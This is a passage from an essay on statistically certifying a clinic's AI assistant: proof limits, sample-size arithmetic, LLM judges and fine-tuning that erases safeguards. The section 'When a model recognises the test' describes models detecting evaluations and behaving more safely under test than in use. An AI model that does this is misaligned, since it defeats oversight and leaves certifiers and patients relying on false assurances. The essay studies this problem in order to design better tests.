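4. The certifier must treat them alike. Passing both lets a misaligned system through, and rejecting both turns away an aligned one.

A certifier who will not risk passing a misaligned system has to reject nearly every aligned one when the test uses nine evenly spaced questions, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the limit is 0.05.

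This argument assumes that the certifier learns only by asking questions. Someone who could open the toy program and read the threshold wouldn't need to ask any. So Agarwal's second obstacle seems weaker than the paper suggests when the certifier has access to the model's internal numbers. In practice, this access would help the clinic little, because nobody can yet use those numbers to predict how a model will treat every description of chest pain.

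A narrow stated purpose helps by shrinking the range of inputs. Agarwal tries to prove that the output of a tiny network, with two inputs and 32 internal units, stays at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast method that never gives a false pass could certify boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the region, but was inconclusive at 64 per cent. The example shows that such guarantees can fall well short of the intended range even for a tiny network, although the requirement may not have held everywhere, since the network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of points.

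The clinic's range of possible inputs is far larger, even though its purpose is narrow. If patients used only 10,000 different words, a 20-word message could take 10⁸⁰ forms. Most of these are nonsense, but no one has a formula that separates the nonsense from a badly spelt message about an emergency. A proof would also need a formula for whether a message describes a warning sign, and there isn't one. Großmann reads Agarwal's results as worst-case limits that leave room for proofs about restricted systems. That seems right, but restricting the purpose is not enough if users can still type whatever they like.

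Proof is more realistic when the guarantee covers the software around the language model. An engineer could plausibly prove that UpDoc's fixed rule for insulin doses never exceeds the clinician's maximum, whatever the model does with the patient's words. Software around the clinic's assistant could also block it from cancelling an appointment until a nurse confirms. For everything that depends on understanding a message, the clinic has to accept a small, stated chance that the assistant passes when it should fail. According to Agarwal, all current evaluations of alignment are statistical in this way.

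### When a model recognises the test

Statistical claims depend on a system behaving the same way in use as in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence on whether language models do. When asked, leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. When researchers intervened inside models to strengthen or weaken their awareness of being tested, the models' safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model. In another experiment, adding or removing a model's written remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on its answers.

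Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation methods refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that learning about evaluation methods can make a model look safer than it is. In the clinic, a model that detected signs of a test might pass more messages to the nurse. The test would then show fewer missed emergencies and more false alarms than occur in use.

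Suppose the assistant never misses a warning sign when it recognises a test, and misses 3 in 100 when it doesn't. If it recognises 90 per cent of the test messages, its miss rate in the test is 0.3 per cent, and it has about a 41 per cent chance (0.997 to the power of 300) of getting through 300 warning signs without a miss. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real messages for tests, its miss rate in use is 2.85 per cent, nearly three times the clinic's limit. A larger test of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the miss rate in the test, but not of the miss rate in use.

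*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* proves that no behavioural test can distinguish two systems that differ only in exchanges the test leaves out. The problem is worse if a system can recognise when it is being tested, because its behaviour can then differ systematically between test and use, rather than only through the tester's choice of messages.

The clinic can best protect itself by making the test as similar to ordinary work as possible. Real past messages are better than invented ones, and they should arrive one at a time through the usual patient accounts, with the calendar and the handover working. A shadow deployment of the kind the FDA describes would be even closer to ordinary work, because the messages would be live. A company-wide audit at a high assurance level could confirm that the test logs were genuine, but not that the model behaved the same way after the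 test.

### How many tests a claim needs

The calculation behind the clinic's 300 messages also works for other limits. A system that fails at a rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests without a failure, a certifier can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

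Suppose a vendor wants one certificate that covers ten groups of patients, divided by age and language, in five settings, such as a city clinic by day and a rural one at night. That makes fifty combinations, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each separately takes about 150,000 tests.

Each of those fifty claims has up to a 5 per cent chance of passing wrongly. If all fifty true rates were just above the limit, the chance that at least one claim would pass would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in all fifty claims at once, the vendor can divide the permitted 5 per cent by fifty, which allows each claim a 0.1 per cent chance of passing wrongly. The natural logarithm of 0.001 is about −6.9, so each combination needs about 6,900 clean tests, for a total of about 345,000.

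Even this is a minimum, because it allows no failures. A system that failed on average once in 10,000 tests would be ten times better than the certificate required. It would still fail about 35 times in 345,000 tests, so it would have practically no chance of passing every test in all fifty combinations. A sensible plan would allow a few failures and add tests to make up for them. Allowing one failure in a combination, for example, raises the number of tests needed for a single claim from 3,000 to about 4,700.

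Someone also has to mark the results. At one minute each, 345,000 messages would take a physician 5,750 hours, or more than three working years. Every test message also has to describe a warning sign. If only 1 in 100 real messages does, the vendor would have to search through 34.5 million to find enough.

All these numbers are valid only if the tests are independent and are a random sample of the use in question, and a certificate should state those assumptions. The 5,657 conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella rated twice came from only 427 people, and someone who receives bad advice about her diabetes once may well receive the same advice again. The sample therefore contains less information than 5,657 conversations with different people would.

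The marking must also be correct. A vendor could save the physician's three years by using a language model as the judge, but *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* warns that such evaluators can introduce hidden dependencies. A system may then appear to have a valid statistical certificate while breaking its safety limits. This could easily happen if the judge and the assistant shared a weakness, such as misinterpreting the same dialect. The paper also derives conditions under which valid certification is still possible. As a precaution, physicians could recheck a random sample of the judge's verdicts, including the passes.

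Finally, test results carry over only if the system stays the same. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues point out that further training on a few examples, even harmless ones, can erase a model's safeguards.

### Ways to need fewer tests

The simplest way to reduce testing is to narrow the certificate. A vendor that sells only to daytime clinics with English-speaking adult patients may need to test only one combination of users and setting. It can also reduce testing by accepting an error rate of 1 in 100 for opening hours while keeping the limit of 1 in 1,000 for missed emergencies.

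Another way to reduce the number of tests is to pool the combinations and make one claim about the average. Three thousand clean tests, spread over the combinations in proportion to their real use, are enough to support that claim. But suppose all fifty combinations are equally common, and the assistant fails 4 per cent of the time in one of them and never in the others. The overall failure rate is 0.08 per cent, so the pooled claim is true. Only about 60 of the tests would come from the combination with failures, and there is about a 9 per cent chance that all of them would pass.

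As a compromise, statisticians can estimate each group's rate partly from the other groups' results, assuming that the rates are similar. The vendor then needs fewer tests for each group, but the certificate depends on that assumption. The assumption is reasonable for patients aged 40 and 50 who write in the same language, but much riskier for Polish speakers if nearly all the evidence comes from English speakers.

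Testers can also look for failures where they expect them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a safety claim should have to survive severe tests, because it asserts that something does not happen. Fifty messages written by a nurse who knows how patients understate chest pain may reveal more faults than thousands of ordinary ones. But the nurse's messages are not a random sample, so a certifier can't calculate a failure rate from them. After the clinic uses them to find and fix faults, it needs a random sample to estimate how often the repaired assistant fails.

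Monitoring after launch can spread the testing over time. The vendor could first show a rate below 1 in 100 in each of the fifty combinations, which takes about 15,000 tests, or 34,000 for joint confidence across all fifty. The certifier could then lower the limit as reviews of random messages added evidence. Groups of patients who rarely write to the clinic would have the weaker guarantee for longest.
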